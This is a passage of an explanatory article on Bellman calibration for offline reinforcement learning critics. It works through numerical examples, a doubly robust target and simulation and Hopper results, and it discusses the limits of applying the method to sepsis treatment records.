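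Both numbers look too high for the rewards. The final reward was 1 for survival and −1 for death, and 38.6% of the 3,070 patients died, so it averaged 0.23 per patient under the doctors' policy. The study also tested extra rewards for improvements in SOFA and blood sugar, but these could add at most 0.15 a day, or 1.05 over the seven days covered. The doctors' average return was therefore at most 1.28, so the estimate for their policy is at least 0.56 too high. The difference of 0.10 between the two policies could still be right, but it is small compared with that error.

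### Grouping states by predicted value

Lars van der Laan and Nathan Kallus proposed a more direct test of a target policy's values in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It uses single steps from the records, so it doesn't need complete episodes in which the target policy made every decision. A value function v is Bellman-calibrated if

v(S) = Eπ[R + γv(S′) | v(S)].

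Among all states with the same predicted value, that value must equal the average of the next reward plus the discounted next prediction when the target policy π chooses the action.

Take the states with a predicted value of 10. If the next reward averages 0.5, the next prediction averages 9 and γ is 0.9, the average target is

0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6,

so the predictions in this bin are 1.4 above their targets.

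The Bellman equation is stricter than Bellman calibration because it must hold in every state separately. A patient's state consists of dozens of measurements, so most states occur only once in the records, and checking them one by one raises the double-sampling problem. A bin holds many states with similar predictions, so researchers can estimate its average, but errors in opposite directions can cancel within it. For example, in an unending task with an average reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, a critic that outputs 10 in every state is Bellman-calibrated, since 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, even though it doesn't distinguish between good and bad states.

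Bellman calibration doesn't guarantee calibration against final outcomes either. Suppose two equally large groups of patients stay for two days, and rewards aren't discounted. Group one receives rewards of 1 and then 4, and group two receives 0 and then 2. On day two the critic outputs 3 for both groups. On day one it outputs 1 + 3 = 4 for group one and 0 + 3 = 3 for group two. The Bellman targets for the predictions of 3 are 3, 4 and 2, which average 3, and the target for the prediction of 4 is 4. The critic is therefore Bellman-calibrated, but the patients with a prediction of 4 receive 5 in total.

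### A target for actions the doctors chose

The records contain the doctors' actions, while the definition refers to the target policy's actions. Van der Laan and Kallus bridge this gap with a doubly robust target:

Ŷ = Σₐ π(a|S) q̂(S, a) + ŵ(A|S)[R + γv(S′) − q̂(S, A)]

Here q̂ is a model's prediction of the reward plus the discounted next value for each action. The weight ŵ is the target policy's probability of the recorded action A divided by the estimated probability that the doctors would choose it. The first term is the model's prediction for the target policy, and the second corrects that prediction using the recorded step.

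Suppose the target policy gives a drug 80% of the time and the doctors gave it 40% of the time. The model predicts 8 with the drug and 6 without it, so its average for the target policy is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6. Patients actually average 9 with the drug and 6 without it, so the correct target is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4.

A recorded patient who got the drug has a weight of 0.8/0.4 = 2, so the target is on average 7.6 + 2 × (9 − 8) = 9.6. For a patient who did not get it, the model's prediction is right, so the target stays at 7.6. Since 40% of patients got the drug, the average target is 0.4 × 9.6 + 0.6 × 7.6 = 8.4, which is the policy's true expected return.

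If the weights were wrong but the model right, the corrections would average zero and the average target would again be correct. The average is biased only when both are wrong, and the bias is then the product of the two errors. If researchers believed the doctors gave the drug half the time, the weight would be 1.6 and the average target 8.24, only 0.16 too low.

Each Bellman target uses the importance weight for only one action because it relies on the critic's own prediction for the next state. Importance sampling over a whole episode instead multiplies the weights for every action, so 20 steps with a weight of 2 each would give a single patient a weight of about a million.

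### From calibration error to value error

Van der Laan and Kallus prove that

value error ≤ √C/(1 − γ) × (calibration error + refinement error).

All three errors are root mean squares over the recorded states. The calibration error measures the gaps between predictions and average targets, such as the 1.4 in the bin at 10. The refinement error is what would remain after replacing each predicted value with the best single number for the states that share it. It is zero for a critic whose values are all exactly double the true ones, because halving them removes the error. For a critic that outputs 10 everywhere, it equals the standard deviation of the true values. The Brier score can be split in a similar way.

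C measures how far the target policy would shift patients from the mix of states in the records. It equals 1 if the mix would stay the same and is large if the policy would often lead to states that are rare in the records.

As with Bellman errors, small gaps can accompany large value errors, which is why the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, C = 1 and no refinement error, a gap of 1.4 in every bin allows a value error of up to 14.

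As with the ECE, chance gaps in either direction make the calibration error look larger than it is. Van der Laan and Kallus avoid squaring this noise by multiplying each record's gap by an estimate of its bin's gap computed without that record. The noise in the two numbers is independent, so it averages out.

### Correcting the values in rounds

Replacing 10 with 8.6 isn't enough, because the targets contain predictions that also need correcting. Suppose half the states in the bin at 10 lead to other states in the same bin, and half lead to states with a correct value of 8. The next prediction then averages 9, as in the example. If g is the corrected value for the bin, each round calculates

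new g = 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5g + 0.5 × 8) = 4.1 + 0.45g.

Starting from 10, this gives 8.6, 7.97 and 7.69, and it settles at 7.45. The original prediction was 2.55 too high, almost twice the first-round gap of 1.4.

Iterated Bellman calibration does this for all bins at once. It leaves the original critic unchanged and learns only a function that converts each old prediction into a new one. In the histogram version, the researcher sorts the original predictions into bins, and each round sets a bin's value to the average of its targets. More bins preserve more of the critic's information but make each average noisier. The theory suggests the number of bins should grow with the cube root of the number of records, so roughly 10 bins for 1,000 records and 100 for a million.

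Isotonic regression chooses the groups from the data instead. It fits the best function that never decreases as the original prediction rises. Suppose predictions of 4, 5 and 6 have average targets of 3, 7 and 5, with the same number of records for each. Isotonic regression keeps the 3 and replaces the 7 and 5 with their average, 6. This can create ties but never reverses the critic's ordering, so it can't correct states that the critic ranks in the wrong order.

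In the isotonic version, the bins can change from round to round, so the proof for the histogram's value error no longer applies. Van der Laan and Kallus recommend a hybrid that chooses the bins with one isotonic fit and then keeps them fixed during the histogram updates.

### What the experiments found

They first tested the corrections in simulations where they could calculate true values by running the target policy. Each simulation produced critics with useful information but the wrong scale, which is the kind of error the method is designed to fix. The table gives mean squared value errors and calibration errors as fractions of the uncorrected critic's errors, over 100 repetitions.

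| Source of the error | Correction | Value error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model too simple, wrong level and scale | Linear | 0.750 | 0.631 |
| Model too simple, wrong level and scale | Isotonic | 0.734 | 0.764 |
| Training stopped after four rounds | Linear | 0.780 | 0.703 |
| Training stopped after four rounds | Isotonic | 0.776 | 0.736 |
| Rewards changed after training | Linear | 0.630 | 0.717 |
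| Rewards changed after training | Isotonic | 0.627 | 0.916 |
| Model too simple, scale distorted unevenly | Linear | 0.972 | 0.986 |
| Model too simple, scale distorted unevenly | Isotonic | 0.916 | 0.537 |
| Model too simple, scale distorted unevenly | Histogram | 0.917 | 0.544 |

After the rewards changed, a correction learned from only 100 recent records reduced the value error by 37%, although the critic had trained on 2,000 old ones. Needing few records is a practical advantage of learning a function of one number instead of a new critic. However, the calibration error is an imperfect guide to the value error. When the scale was unevenly distorted, isotonic correction nearly halved the calibration error but reduced the value error by only 8%.

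The second test used logged data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 11 target policies and 20 random splits of the data. For critics trained with 1,000 updates, the hybrid method reduced the calibration error by 21%. The mean squared Bellman error barely changed, at 1.002 times its original value, and the error in each policy's estimated average return fell by only about 2%. Linear and purely isotonic corrections sometimes made the calibration worse. Deliberately undertrained critics, stopped after 100 updates, improved much more.

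The correction therefore seems most useful for critics that rank states well but have the wrong scale. The experiments include no medical records, so the correction remains untested for sepsis policies.

### Coverage and cancelling errors

The guarantees hold only if the doctors sometimes chose the actions that the target policy favours. If the policy always gives a high dose in some state and the doctors gave it once in a hundred cases, each such record gets a weight of 100, and a few patients determine the result. The simulations capped weights at 20, which limits the noise but can bias the targets. If the doctors never gave the dose, no record can correct the model's prediction for it. The doctors never left critically ill patients untreated, so Bellman calibration can't show how many would die under the policy that never treats them.

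Van der Laan and Kallus suggest calibrating Q-values for the recorded actions when coverage is poor, as they did for Hopper. The target policy is then used only to choose the next action, and the first action needs no weight. But this checks the Q-values only for treatments the doctors gave. An inflated Q-value for an untried treatment can still enter the targets through the next state, with no recorded outcomes to check it against.

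Calibration on medical records also assumes that the recorded state includes whatever influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Zhang and colleagues note that their data may not fully capture clinicians' judgement or decisions about antimicrobial drugs. If doctors gave higher doses to patients who looked worse in ways that nobody recorded, the targets for high doses would be too low, and a critic calibrated to them would have the same bias.

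Errors within a bin can cancel even with plenty of data, as they did in the two-state example, where the critic gave the easy and hard versions of B the same value. The corrections can't separate such states, because states with the same original value also get the same corrected value. If the original estimate stays flat when a patient's blood pressure collapses, so does the corrected estimate. Splitting the bin by blood pressure would reveal the error if both groups included enough patients who received the treatments the target policy would choose.
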